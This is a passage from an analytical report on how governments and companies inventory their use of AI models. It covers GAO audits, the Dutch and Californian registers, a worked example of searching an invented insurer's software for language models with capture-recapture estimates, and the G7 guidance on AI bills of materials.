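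GAO did not estimate how many other uses were missing, which would have been hard. About 80% of the listed uses involved a contractor, but as of May 2025 the procurement office had not searched the IRS's existing contracts for AI. An official said that thousands of documents remained unexamined. Procurement staff doubted that a keyword search would find everything, because contracts specify the result the agency wants and often don't mention the technology that will produce it. For example, a long contract for identity verification could omit the term "AI" entirely. An official who had tried such searches still thought they were feasible. The IRS also owned contract-management software, listed in the inventory, with an AI feature for searching the full text of contracts, but the procurement office had no plans to use it for this purpose.

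A staff shortage was part of the problem. The team that maintained the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its people in 2025 and stopped its quality reviews, which required meetings with the owner of each use. It began to accept entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, reasoning that a partial entry was better than none. This is sensible for coverage, since even a bare entry gives the team someone to ask, but it is less useful for quickly finding which systems depend on a particular supplier.

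GAO's most recent inventory audit, from May 2026, examined the Small Business Administration. The agency published no inventory from 2021 to 2024. It published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses, all in early development, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*. Until 2023, officials believed they had nothing to report, according to ExecutiveGov. In 2024 they kept an internal list but did not publish it, citing poor documentation and staff turnover. That year Senator Joni Ernst asked why the agency had not reported its use of AI to detect loan fraud, which it had publicly acknowledged. GAO recommended that the agency specify who is responsible for the inventory and write down its procedures, and the agency agreed.

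### The Dutch register and California's survey

The Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, compared the government's public Algorithm Register with its own count of AI systems. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), it selected 70 government organisations based on their effect on citizens and businesses, and asked each to list the AI systems it was using, had used or had experimented with in the past five years. All 70 replied. They reported 433 systems, of which only 22 (5%) were in the register.

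The 5% figure makes the register look worse than it was. Of the 433 systems, only 120 were in use, while 167 were experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status. Still, the register covered at most 18% of the systems in use, assuming every registered system was among those 120. Organisations also did not have to register everything. Government policy gave them until the end of 2025 to publish all systems with a significant impact, and EU law was due to require registration of high-risk systems in 2026.

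The audit office's count is also probably low. The office relied on what organisations reported and did not check whether the answers were correct or complete. It left out military and national security systems, as well as AI that civil servants used on their own initiative. A few organisations did not know their systems well enough to rule out that they were using a kind that EU law was about to prohibit. The reported systems ranged from antivirus software to fraud detection, so an organisation with a narrow definition of AI would have listed fewer systems than another with the same software.

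Organisations classified most of their AI systems as minimal risk, according to *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the English summary of an audit by the Netherlands Court of Audit. The court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, said in the summary that organisations had an incentive to do so because minimal-risk systems do not have to meet all the requirements, and he wanted some form of outside oversight. The audit doesn't establish that anyone deliberately misclassified a system, and about two-thirds of the systems mainly improved internal processes and had no direct effect on the public.

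California had a similar problem with self-classification. A 2023 law requires the California Department of Technology to list the high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies every year. The law defines these as systems that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions about housing, education, jobs, credit, health care and criminal justice. For its 2025 report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System*, the department sent the definition and a form to 204 agencies and followed up with weekly reminders. It received 198 replies (197 according to another passage of the report), and none reported a high-risk system.

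The news site CalMatters (2025) disputed the finding in May. It reported that California used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend, and had used predictive technology to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people. The corrections department and the unemployment agency had both answered the survey, so a low response rate does not explain the zero. Their officials either read the definition narrowly or did not think of these systems when they filled in the form.

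The next report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (June 2026), instead lists six systems in use. Three of them score or assess prisoners and parolees, and one checks unemployment claims for fraud. The other two, at California State University, supervise remote exams and detect AI-written assignments. The list includes systems that the state had failed to report a year earlier, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

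For this second survey, the department asked 182 agencies, received 175 replies and interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. The interviews can't account for the rise from zero to six, because the department would not have interviewed an agency that wrongly answered "none". If anything, they shortened the list, since six agencies later withdrew systems they had initially reported. Each agency makes the final decision about its own systems, which the department attributes to the state's decentralized form of government.

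California's definitions would also exclude many embedded language models. To count as an automated decision system, a program must produce "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. A four-line summary of a claimant's file is arguably none of these, even if the official who decides the claim reads nothing else. Only one entry in the 2026 list has a name that identifies it as a language model. It is a customized GPT that the university tested for finding job applicants who met the minimum qualifications and has since discontinued.

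### Why a list of uses misses models

GAO and the IRS disagreed about an inventory entry that covered two tools for programmers. One translated old computer code into a newer language, and the other was a chatbot that answered questions about the code. The project team confirmed that the tools operated independently. GAO wanted a separate entry for each so that the agency could weigh their benefits and risks individually. The officials in charge of the inventory replied that both tools belonged to the same scenario, and that a use case may involve several models. The officials had a reasonable case under the wording of OMB's definition. But if they are right, nobody can work out the number of models from the number of entries.

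Suppose a parks agency's inventory has one entry for its permit website, which reads "answering questions about permits" and names the company that built the site. The site uses three models, which the company rents from two suppliers. One detects the visitor's language, another drafts the answer and the third checks the draft for anything offensive. The entry can be complete under OMB's rules without mentioning any of these models, and it will still be correct if the company replaces the one that drafts answers. If the White House told an official to remove that model's supplier, the official would have no reason to look at this entry.

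Conversely, if thirty offices use the same model to summarize reports, the agency could cover all of them with one line among its common uses. The person who fills in the form is usually responsible for the job the software does, and knows what the software is for but may know very little about how it works. The IRS officials who had hired ID.me to verify identities could describe that use accurately without knowing that it involved AI.

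Agencies still have good reasons to list uses rather than models. A taxpayer couldn't learn from a list of models whether one of them had helped select her return for audit, and an agency can't judge a model's risk without knowing what the model does. Federal rules therefore attach their main safeguards to uses. Agencies had until April 2026 to test high-impact uses, assess their effects and meet other minimum requirements, or end those uses.

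The definition of "high-impact" also lets agencies keep embedded models out of closer scrutiny. It applies only when the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect. Agencies classified about 12% of their 2025 uses as high-impact. They put another 110 in a new category for uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but the agency has decided are not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for the decision. She considered the definition extremely narrow.

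Some of those agencies may be right about their own systems. A caseworker who reads a summary, opens the file and then decides has not based the decision principally on the summary. When busy, the same caseworker may not open the file, but the inventory entry would be the same. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, and that the wording might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover most summarizers and many of the models that sort cases, but it would also require much of the paperwork that OMB's list of twenty common uses was meant to avoid.

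## Searching one insurer's claims system

An organisation that wants a list of models instead of a list of uses has to search its software, and every search method misses some kinds of model. This section uses an invented insurer because nobody has a complete list of a real company's models to check a search against.

The invented company is an insurer that handles car and home claims. Its claims system contains six language models:

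- The mail classifier, which the insurer's own developers wrote, sorts incoming email into new claims, questions and complaints. It calls a hosted model directly.
- The call summarizer is a feature of the purchased call-centre software and writes three lines after each phone call. The vendor's servers call the model.
- The invoice reader extracts dates and amounts from garage bills. It uses a model that the insurer's cloud provider resells.
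- The redactor removes names and addresses from claim files before outside analysts get them. It runs a small open-weight model on the insurer's own server, inside a container (a sealed bundle that holds a program and everything it needs).
- The letter tool is a package that rewrites claim decisions in plainer language. It sends the text to the insurer's model gateway.
- The morning script belongs to a claims handler. At six every weekday it reads the shared claims mailbox from her laptop and lists the urgent messages, using a model account that she pays for herself.

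The auditor who searches the system starts with none of this information.

### Package lists and source code

The search starts with package lists because they take minutes to produce. A tool lists every package in each program, including transitive dependencies, and checks the names against known packages for calling or running models. A software bill of materials (SBOM) holds much the same information in a standard format.

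The mail classifier's list includes its supplier's client package, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the program calls a model. The invoice reader's list has only the cloud provider's general package, which half the insurer's programs use to store photographs of damaged cars. The redactor's list includes a library for running models, but only if the tool looks inside the container as well as at the server that hosts it. The letter tool sends ordinary web requests, so it needs no AI package. The auditor has no package list for the call summarizer, which runs on the vendor's servers, or for the morning script, which exists only on a laptop.

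A keyword search of the source code is almost as quick, but many of its results are useless. In a car insurer's code, "model" turns up wherever a program stores the make and model of a vehicle, and "Claude" turns up in the test data as a policyholder's name. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) describes the same problem on a much larger scale. Its researchers wanted to find developers who had used ChatGPT or Copilot in their own work, so they searched GitHub for those names in the notes and discussions that accompany code. Most of the results they inspected at first were false hits, largely from projects that built ChatGPT or Copilot into a product. The insurer's auditor would want the results that these researchers discarded, but a keyword search can't separate the two kinds because they contain the same words.

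Source code analysis removes many false hits by checking whether a program calls a model. Zine, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *How Developers Configure LLM Inference*, began with 10,283 Python projects from a keyword search of GitHub. Their analyser broke each project's code into statements and looked for calls through three widely used libraries. It found such calls in 5,398 projects, or 52%. The rest may include projects that only mentioned a library in their documentation and projects that called a model through a library the study did not cover.

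The analyser also has to work out which model a call requests, and the model's name may not appear near the call. AQtive Guard's *Discovering AI in Your Codebase* (2026), a vendor's description of its own product, gives an example in which a program calls Anthropic's service and gets the model's name from a function in a different file. That function returns a value that the program stored earlier, on one of two branches. Tracing both branches backwards shows that the program may use either Claude Haiku 4 or Claude Opus 4. A keyword search might find both names, but it couldn't show that either reaches the call.

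According to AQtive Guard, its product identifies 85% of the language models in the thousand most popular public repositories on GitHub. The figure comes from internal tests, and the company doesn't explain how it counted the models its product missed. Zine and colleagues give more detail, although they too were checking their own tool. They inspected 180 detections by hand and found 174 correct. Most of the errors were calls to another library's "generate" function. They also inspected 90 of the rejected projects and found no missed call to the three libraries, though the miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. All of this was open-source Python code that developers had recently worked on, and results would probably be worse on an insurer's twenty-year-old Java programs.

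The larger weakness is that some information isn't in the code. Zine and colleagues could not determine the value of 22.9% of the settings they extracted, often because the program gets it from a user or an environment variable when it starts. That share covers all kinds of settings, such as the maximum length of an answer, not just model names. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* found 28,065 projects that used Hugging Face's libraries but could link only 12,180 of them to a model listed on the site. A hand check of 50 links found no errors. Both studies suggest that the results of such an analysis are mostly right and that its main fault is omission.

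At the insurer, the analysis finds the mail classifier's call and the name of its model. It also finds the invoice reader's call, but not the model's name, which is in a settings file on the server. The insurer's own code calls the letter tool in a single line, to simplify a letter. If the analyser also opens installed packages, it finds that the letter tool sends a request, in a format that many model suppliers accept, to an address read from an environment variable. The auditor then has to ask the operations staff for the variable's live value. The redactor's model appears in the instructions for building its container, which an analyser limited to Python would skip.

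### Model files

A search for model files can find only the redactor, because it is the only component that keeps a model on the insurer's machines. Soto's *From Discovery to Defense* lists the traces that local models leave. The list, from Splunk, which sells log-search software, includes files ending in .gguf, a common format for small models; folders with names such as .ollama; and the ports on which model-running programs wait for requests.

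Some of these traces are just as common in ordinary software. Many web programs use ports 8000 and 8080, for example. One of Soto's ready-made searches looks for Jan, a program for running models, by matching any program whose name contains "jan", so at the insurer it would also flag january_renewals.exe.

Narrower rules can miss the redactor. Splunk's *LLM Model File Creation* raises an alert when a model file appears on a Windows machine, but the redactor runs on Linux and its file arrived two years ago. An article on VentureBeat recommends looking for .gguf files larger than 2 GB, but the redactor's file is under 1 GB because its model has 1.5 billion parameters at roughly half a byte each. The auditor may also have to unpack the container before the search can reach the file. It helps to check the first bytes of large files as well as their names, because a GGUF file starts with the letters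 "GGUF" even if somebody has renamed it weights.dat.

### Logs, bills and access grants

The mail classifier can be confirmed from network logs because its server contacts the model supplier for every message. Products that search such logs usually compare the addresses with a catalogue of applications. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000, but as Canale and Soulis point out, it can't be used to discover an application that isn't listed. The invoice reader's requests are mixed in with the photographs of dented cars, and nothing in the logs points to the call summarizer or the redactor.

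If each program has its own key for the gateway, the gateway's log identifies the letter tool and its model. If all the programs share one key, the auditor learns only that some program used a model.

At six in the morning the claims handler's laptop is at her home, so the office network has no record of the morning script. A scan of the laptop could catch the script, but only while it is running. Canale and Soulis tested this with a script that opened a connection to a model supplier every ten seconds and closed it after five. Their detector reported the script in 15 of 40 scans run at random intervals. The detector missed another script, which ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan.

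The morning script runs for forty seconds a day. If the insurer scans laptops once an hour, at a random minute, it has about a 1% chance of catching the script on a given morning. Over 250 working days, the chance of catching it at least once rises to about 94%. But a scan that always starts at quarter past the hour will never catch a script that always starts on the hour. Canale and Soulis ran into this effect in their main tests, where the scans and the script both kept regular schedules. The detector caught the script in three of five runs with ordinary user rights and in none of five with administrator rights. Timing differences of up to a second or so caused the different results, not the rights.

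They also compared their detector with two simple rules that flagged programs that kept a connection open and ran commands, regardless of the remote service. Each rule flagged four of nine ordinary workloads, including a routine package installation. The detector flagged none of the nine and caught all twelve test agents in most of their runs. These results come from one workstation, and the developers had used some of the same tests to correct the detector, so they probably overstate its accuracy. Windows can also record new processes and connections continuously, which would catch short scripts, but the insurer would have to store and search much more data.

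Bills are good evidence for the components the insurer pays for directly. Finance has an invoice for the mail classifier, and the cloud bill has a line for the invoice reader. The auditor can also list the models that are active in the cloud account. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes such a check on an Amazon account, where 31 models were available and four were active. One of the four was a customized classifier missing from the company's register of AI systems. The classifier's name begins with "acme", which suggests a demonstration account. We also can't estimate an error rate from one success.

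The gateway has a single account with each supplier, so its invoices combine the letter tool with every other program that uses the gateway. The call summarizer is included in the call-centre subscription. The company would see the handler's payments only if she claimed them as expenses. Searching code and settings for keys is also worthwhile, since many suppliers' keys begin with a recognizable prefix, but it finds the same directly paid components as the bills.

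The mail administrator can list the access grants to the claims mailbox. The insurer's list has eleven entries, including one for the mail classifier and one that the handler named "Morning helper". A grant doesn't indicate whether the program uses a language model, but the auditor can easily ask about eleven programs. The call-centre software also has a grant, to the customer records. Unlike invoices and package lists, grants show what each component can read. The "Morning helper" grant covers the whole mailbox, including medical reports from injured drivers, although the script needs only the subject lines.

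### Asking suppliers and staff

The auditor depends on the vendor for information about the call summarizer. In another VentureBeat article, Merritt Baer, security chief of the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, suggests asking suppliers which models they rely on, where those models run and what the product falls back on if one is unavailable. The call-centre vendor might answer only that it works with several AI companies. But according to its release notes from last spring, call summaries are now on by default, so the feature exists and is probably running. The auditor may still need to test the summaries to find out which model writes them. The letter tool's public change notes mention an optional "AI rewriting" feature, but few auditors would read the notes for a package so far down the list.

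Staff can describe their work more reliably than they can classify their software, as the ID.me case at the IRS suggests. The auditor therefore asks the claims staff how a claim gets from the first phone call to a payment, and which steps nobody does by hand any more. They say that the call notes appear automatically. The developers remember the mail classifier and the invoice reader, but the engineer who built the redactor has left. The handler will mention her script only if she doesn't expect to be punished for it, so the auditor should agree an amnesty with management before the interviews.

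### Switching off one supplier

The auditor can also cut off a supplier in a test environment. Baer recommends disabling the supplier's key, watching for 48 hours, and recording what breaks, what quietly gets worse, and which errors the company's emergency plans don't cover.

At the insurer, the auditor sets up a copy of the claims system, runs two hundred old claims through it and saves the results. Running the same claims a second time before changing anything is worthwhile, because a language model may word its answer differently each time and those differences are not evidence of a failure. The auditor then disables the key for the mail classifier's supplier and runs the claims again.

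The mail classifier's developers programmed it to put a message in the general queue if no answer comes within ten seconds. The only sign of trouble is that all the messages end up in that queue, so someone who watched only for errors would have missed it.

The same supplier developed the invoice reader's model, but the invoice reader keeps working because it reaches the model with the cloud provider's credentials. To test the dependence properly, the auditor also has to block that supplier's models in the cloud account and at the gateway. The invoice reader then fails, but the letter tool still produces letters because the gateway automatically sends its requests to a second supplier. Only the gateway's log shows the change. The insurer uses the letter tool only when it rejects a claim, so the tool would not have run if none of the two hundred test claims had been rejected.

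The call summarizer and the morning script are outside the test environment, so the test doesn't cover them. The redactor is inside it but keeps working, as it should, because it doesn't use the supplier that was switched off. A switch-off is therefore better suited to answering a question about one supplier, like the Pentagon's, than to compiling a complete inventory.

The table below compares the methods. "Yes" means the method gives good evidence of a language model, and "hint" means the auditor would have to follow up.

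| Method | Mail classifier | Call summarizer | Invoice reader | Redactor | Letter tool | Morning script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package lists | Hint | No | Hint | Hint | No | No |
| Source code analysis | Yes | No | Yes | Hint | Hint | No |
| Search for model files | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Network logs | Yes | No | Hint | No | Hint | No |
| Gateway log | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
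| Laptop scan | No | No | No | No | No | If running |
| Bills and keys | Yes | No | Yes | No | Hint | No |
| Access grants | Hint | Hint | No | No | No | Hint |
| Supplier questions and release notes | No | Yes | No | No | Hint | No |
| Interviews | Yes | Hint | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Switch-off of one supplier | Yes | No | Yes | No | Hint | No |

Five methods give good evidence of the mail classifier, which the developers would have mentioned anyway. The call summarizer, the redactor and the letter tool each depend on a single method for detection. An auditor with little time would do better to combine methods that find different things, such as bills, the gateway log, a search for model files, supplier questions and interviews, which together find all six. The auditor has to choose methods largely by this kind of reasoning, because there seem to be no published measurements of how many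 models turn up in bills, access grants, release notes or interviews.

### Estimating what the search missed

The claims system is only one part of the company. Suppose a code scan across all the insurer's software finds 18 uses of language models, a search of network logs finds 15, and 9 uses appear in both. The insurer then knows of 18 + 15 − 9 = 24 uses.

The overlap makes it possible to estimate how many uses neither search found, by a method known as capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count fish: they mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. In the insurer's case, the network logs picked up 9 of the 18 uses that the code scan had found, or half. If they pick up half of all the uses in the company, then their 15 are half of the total:

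18 × 15 / 9 = 30

By this estimate six uses are still missing, and the insurer's coverage is 24 out of 30, or 80%.

When counts are small, it is better to use Chapman's slightly different formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains the formula and uses it to compare two ways of extracting links between mathematical results. For the insurer, it gives an estimate of (19 × 16 / 10) − 1 = 29.4 uses. The usual 95% interval is about 22 to 37, but 24 uses are already known, so the useful range is 24 to 37. If the true total were 37, the insurer's coverage would be only 65%.

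Even that range depends on the two searches being independent, meaning that a use found by one search is no more likely than any other use to be found by the second. This is unlikely at the insurer, because a program that calls a supplier directly is easy to find in both code and network logs, while one that goes through a gateway or a reseller is harder to find in either.

Suppose the company has 40 uses, 20 of them easy to find and 20 hard. The code scan finds 14 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones, and the network logs find 12 and 3. The totals are 18 and 15, as before. The expected overlap is 14 × 12 / 20 = 8.4 in the easy group and 4 × 3 / 20 = 0.6 in the hard group, or 9 in all, so the formula again gives 30. The insurer would believe it had missed 6 uses when it had missed 16.

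*Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021), which deals with two overlapping lists, calls this kind of link positive dependence. Positive dependence makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Even a weak link can matter. In a simulation in *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021), the second of three samples included 60% of the cases in the first sample and 50% of the others. The three samples together missed 12.5% of all cases, but a calculation that treated the first two as independent put the share missed at 4.6%.

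Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. If the network team concentrates on servers that the code scan didn't cover, the two searches overlap less. If the company actually had 30 uses and the searches still found 18 and 15, an overlap of only 6 would give an estimate of 45. At the insurer, positive dependence seems more likely, so 30 is better read as a cautious minimum than as a best guess.

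Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a problem where the true count was known. In each run, two programs replayed recorded sessions of AI agents, making 316 to 353 actions, while two sets of logs recorded the actions. The test setup interrupted both sets at the same moment, for 15 to 45 seconds. The 95% range estimated from these two sets alone contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. Because the logs had failed together, their overlap gave little information about what both had missed.

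Theodoro then added a third record, the state of the system at the end of the run, which showed the lasting effects of many actions. The range now contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs excluded for technical faults count as failures. The third record helped because the interruption did not affect it. It showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others. The insurer's equivalent would be a source that misses programs for reasons unrelated to code and network traffic. Interviews might qualify, although developers also tend to remember the programs that are easiest to find.

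Mistakes in matching also distort the estimate. The code scan lists a file and the network log lists a server, so the auditor has to decide whether the two entries refer to the same use. If the auditor wrongly treats two programs on one server as a single use, the overlap rises from 9 to 10 and the estimate falls to 27. Missing a true match lowers the overlap to 8 and raises the estimate to about 34. In one of Theodoro's simulations, matching actions by their apparent effect produced ranges that contained the true count 40% of the time, compared with about 95% when exact identifiers were used. According to Theodoro, an auditor can't detect such errors from the estimate itself, and so has to look for them in how the records were made.

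The formula's estimate of 30 excludes purchased products whose vendors call the model, such as the call summarizer, because neither the code scan nor the network logs can find them. The insurer should therefore report "about 30 uses of the kinds that code scans and network logs can find" and count purchased products separately.

A random sample avoids several of these problems. Suppose the insurer has 400 programs and purchased products. The auditor picks 50 at random, examines each as thoroughly as possible, and finds 6 uses of language models, 3 of which were already among the 24. That suggests that the 24 are about half of all the uses, for a total of about 48. Six finds are too few for a precise estimate, and a thorough examination can still miss something, but conspicuous models are no longer more likely to get into the sample. The insurer could also plant a few test programs that call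 models and see how many the search finds. Researchers have tested software inspections similarly, by putting 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents.

### How quickly the list ages

The auditor's list can become outdated the same afternoon. Whoever runs the gateway can send the letter tool's requests to a different supplier by changing one setting, and the call-centre vendor can replace its model overnight without telling anyone. The redactor's model changes only when somebody rebuilds the container, so its entry might stay correct for years.

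There seem to be no measurements of how fast real inventories go out of date. For illustration, if 5% of the entries became wrong each month, 54% would still be right after a year. At 10% a month, 28% would be.

The search tools also go out of date. Canale and Soulis's detector relies on a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for the addresses of AI services. An earlier version lacked one of the address ranges that Anthropic publishes. It also reported leftovers of a GitHub Copilot tool that nobody had installed, because another version of Copilot had begun to use the same folder. An auditor who reuses last year's catalogue may get a list that looks stable only because the catalogue lacks newer tools and services.

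Most of these components are better rechecked on their own schedules than in one full search on a set date. The insurer can check the gateway log and the cloud bill every month with little effort, and search each container for model files whenever somebody rebuilds it. For the call summarizer, someone has to read the vendor's release notes as they come out. The morning script will probably stop when the handler changes jobs or cancels her card. Its inventory entry will then describe a model that nobody uses, while the access grant to the claims mailbox may still be open.

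## The G7 bill of materials for AI

The insurer's auditor had to search for models because no supplier had listed them. Software suppliers can already list ordinary packages in a software bill of materials (SBOM), and in May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published guidance on doing the same for AI. A customer with such lists could look up a model in minutes, if the supplier knew about the model and listed it.

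### How an ordinary SBOM works

An SBOM has a short record for each component of a program. In CISA's 2026 baseline, the record has eight fields: the component's name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, hash, the method of computing the hash, and its relationship to other components. Nine more fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author and the tool used to create it.

Identifiers let a computer match a component with entries in other databases. A common kind, the package URL, puts the type, name and version on one line, such as pkg:pypi/image-tools@1.8 for an invented Python package. If the file on a server has a different hash from the one in the SBOM, it is not the file that the SBOM describes, even if the name matches.

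Suppose the insurer has an invoice portal that includes the package pdf-reader 3.2, which includes image-tools 1.8. The portal's SBOM has three records and two relationships, one from the portal to pdf-reader and one from pdf-reader to image-tools. The relationships form the dependency graph.

A researcher reports that attackers can take over any program that opens a picture with image-tools 1.8. The insurer's security software searches all the company's SBOMs for that package, finds it in this one, and follows the relationships up to pdf-reader and the portal. The insurer now knows that it has to protect the portal and that it needs a new version of pdf-reader, since its own developers never chose image-tools. If the maker of pdf-reader instead publishes a notice that its package never uses the faulty part, the insurer can leave the portal alone.

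The first version of the baseline, from 2021, only required an SBOM to cover direct dependencies, so this one could have stopped at pdf-reader. Log4Shell, a flaw made public that December, was in a logging package that many developers didn't know they were using. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) puts the number of software projects with this hidden dependency at more than 10 million. The 2026 baseline also covers indirect dependencies.

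If pdf-reader sent its pictures to a hosted language model instead of using image-tools, the same search would stop at the package that sends the requests.

### How far governments require SBOMs

US policy has moved away from insisting on SBOMs. After a 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity, the White House told agencies to collect signed statements from suppliers about how securely they develop software, and to collect SBOMs where appropriate. In January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) withdrew those instructions as unproven and burdensome. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but each agency decides whether its contracts require SBOMs. The administration had already dropped a plan to make the federal procurement rules require the suppliers' statements, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software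 De-Simplified* (2026).

A June 2026 proposal would rewrite part of those procurement rules, bringing together existing bans on certain suppliers' products. Contractors would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" before declaring that they comply. That inquiry would cover accessible information the contractor already has but would not include an audit, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026). Under this wording, a contractor would probably have to check an SBOM it already had, but would not have to get one if it had never asked for one.

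Some rules are stricter. Since March 2023, companies seeking US approval for medical "cyber devices" have had to submit an SBOM, and the regulator can refuse an application with a deficient one, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM in the technical documentation for products with digital elements, and the EU AI Act has its own documentation duties.

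These SBOM rules cover software in general. An amendment drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 would require a bill of materials specifically for the Defense Department's AI that describes all the models, including fine-tuned ones and those trained internally.

### What the G7 guidance asks for

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wrote its guidance between August 2025 and February 2026. The national cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries, including CISA, worked on it with the European Commission. Italy and Germany led the work. The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal requirement or technical standard. It supplements the ordinary SBOM.

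The guidance groups 50 fields into seven clusters. The metadata cluster describes the SBOM itself, and the system cluster describes the whole AI system and how data moves through it. One cluster covers the models, and another covers the datasets used to train or test them. The remaining three cover infrastructure, security measures, and performance figures such as uptime.

An auditor looking for a model would start with two fields in the system cluster. "System components" lists what the system includes, such as models, databases and other tools. "System data flow" describes how data moves between the components. The working group's examples for this field include the APIs (programming interfaces) of external services the system uses, which would cover a hosted model.

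The data flow field matters because the group defines a dependency more narrowly than CISA does. Under the group's definition, one piece of software has to include another or largely derive from it, so an author who followed it literally would leave a hosted model out of the dependency graph. The hosted model should still get its own entry in the models cluster, because that cluster covers the models that a system *uses*.

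Data flow is also hard to search by computer, because the author can provide a link, a reference or a description. Someone searching ten thousand SBOMs for a particular model supplier would find an SBOM that names the service the software calls, but not one that only links to a diagram.

The models cluster has 13 fields. The identifier should be a common one, such as a package URL, but authors may add an organisation's own labels. The version field contains the producer's version number, or "unknown" if there is none. The hash can be computed from the file of trained parameters. The producer is the company that created the model, and there may be several if one company trained it and another fine-tuned it.

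No field specifically names the company that runs the model. In July 2026, Microsoft changed Copilot to let OpenAI process some requests itself. That change might have altered only the data flow description, and only if the description's author had recorded where the requests went.

The group considered including a field for how much a system can decide or do by itself. It recognized that autonomy affects how much damage a compromised system could cause, but left the field out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy differently. Without the field, the SBOM may not distinguish a model that drafts emails from one that sends them.

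The guidance applies to "AI systems" without defining them, which is a bigger problem for embedded models. A company whose help-desk software contains one summarizer might reasonably consider its product ordinary software and supply an ordinary SBOM.

### An entry for the mail classifier

The table below shows how the insurer could fill in the main fields for its mail classifier. The model is called Example Small and comes from an invented supplier, Example AI.

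| Field | Entry | Can the insurer complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| System name | Claims mail classifier | Yes |
| System components | Classifier program; Example AI's client package; Example Small (hosted) | Yes |
| System data flow | Email text goes from the claims mailbox to Example AI's API; a category comes back | Yes, up to the supplier's API |
| System data usage | Link to Example AI's terms on logging and training | Only from what the supplier publishes |
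| Model name | Example Small | Yes |
| Model identifier | example-small-latest | Partly: this is the supplier's own alias |
| Model version | Unknown | No, unless the supplier discloses it |
| Model timestamp | Unknown | No, unless the supplier discloses it |
| Model producer | Example AI | Yes, if the supplier developed the model itself |
| Model hash value | Unknown | No |
| Model training properties | Link to Example AI's documentation | Only from what the supplier publishes |
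| Model license | Link to Example AI's terms of service | Yes |

This entry would be enough to find the classifier if the insurer had to stop using Example AI. It would be less useful if Example AI announced a fault in one version of the model, because the alias doesn't show which version is in use. The insurer could request a dated version instead and record the date, but it would still have to trust Example AI not to alter that version. Even if Example AI published a hash, the insurer couldn't check it, because it never receives the model file.

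CISA asks authors to distinguish information that they don't know from information that they are withholding. The insurer doesn't know the hash, but Example AI does, so its own SBOM would have to provide the hash or mark it as withheld. CISA also allows one SBOM to link to another, so the insurer could link its entry to an SBOM that Example AI maintains instead of copying details it can't verify.

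The redactor's entry would be much easier to complete. Its open-weight model is on the insurer's own server, so the insurer can compute the hash and look up the name and licence. The insurer depends on the call-centre vendor to write the call summarizer's entry. If the vendor rents the model from another company, its entry will have the same gaps as the insurer's entry for the mail classifier.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

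The G7 guidance specifies what information to record but not which file format to use. Most authors would use SPDX or CycloneDX, the two widely used SBOM formats. CISA recommends that organisations accept any widely used format that works with others, so a customer may have to handle both.

SPDX 3.0, which the Linux Foundation released in April 2024, treats a model as a kind of package with additional fields. It records the version in packageVersion, the maker in originatedBy and the distributor in suppliedBy. The last two would be useful for the insurer's invoice reader, whose model comes from one company through another company's cloud. Other fields cover training, known limitations and risks, and a "contains" relationship links a system to its parts.

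CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit. It lists a model as a component with a type, name, version and package URL. Since June 2023, authors have also been able to attach a model card, a structured description of the model's purpose, training and limits. They can record a supplier's API and the data sent to it in a separate list for services. A hosted model could reasonably go in either list, so a search should cover both.

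*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 people contributed to the AI part of SPDX, considering 103 possible fields and adopting 36. In interviews, ten practitioners from outside the group described the information they needed about AI systems. The new fields covered all of it except configuration and deployment, which the group had postponed to version 3.1 because they were difficult to capture. This gap is serious for hosted models because a configuration setting often determines which model the program calls.

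### How complete the entries are

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much of an SBOM for AI a computer can fill in from public information. They collected the records of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. About 84% of these generate text. For each model, they ran an OWASP generator that reads the model's public pages, writes a CycloneDX file and scores it out of 100.

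The score has five parts. For each part, the generator works out the share of fields present and multiplies it by a weight: 20 points each for required fields, metadata and basic component information, 30 for the model card and 10 for external links. The average shares were 100%, 40%, 81.75%, 19.51% and 68.02%, which gives

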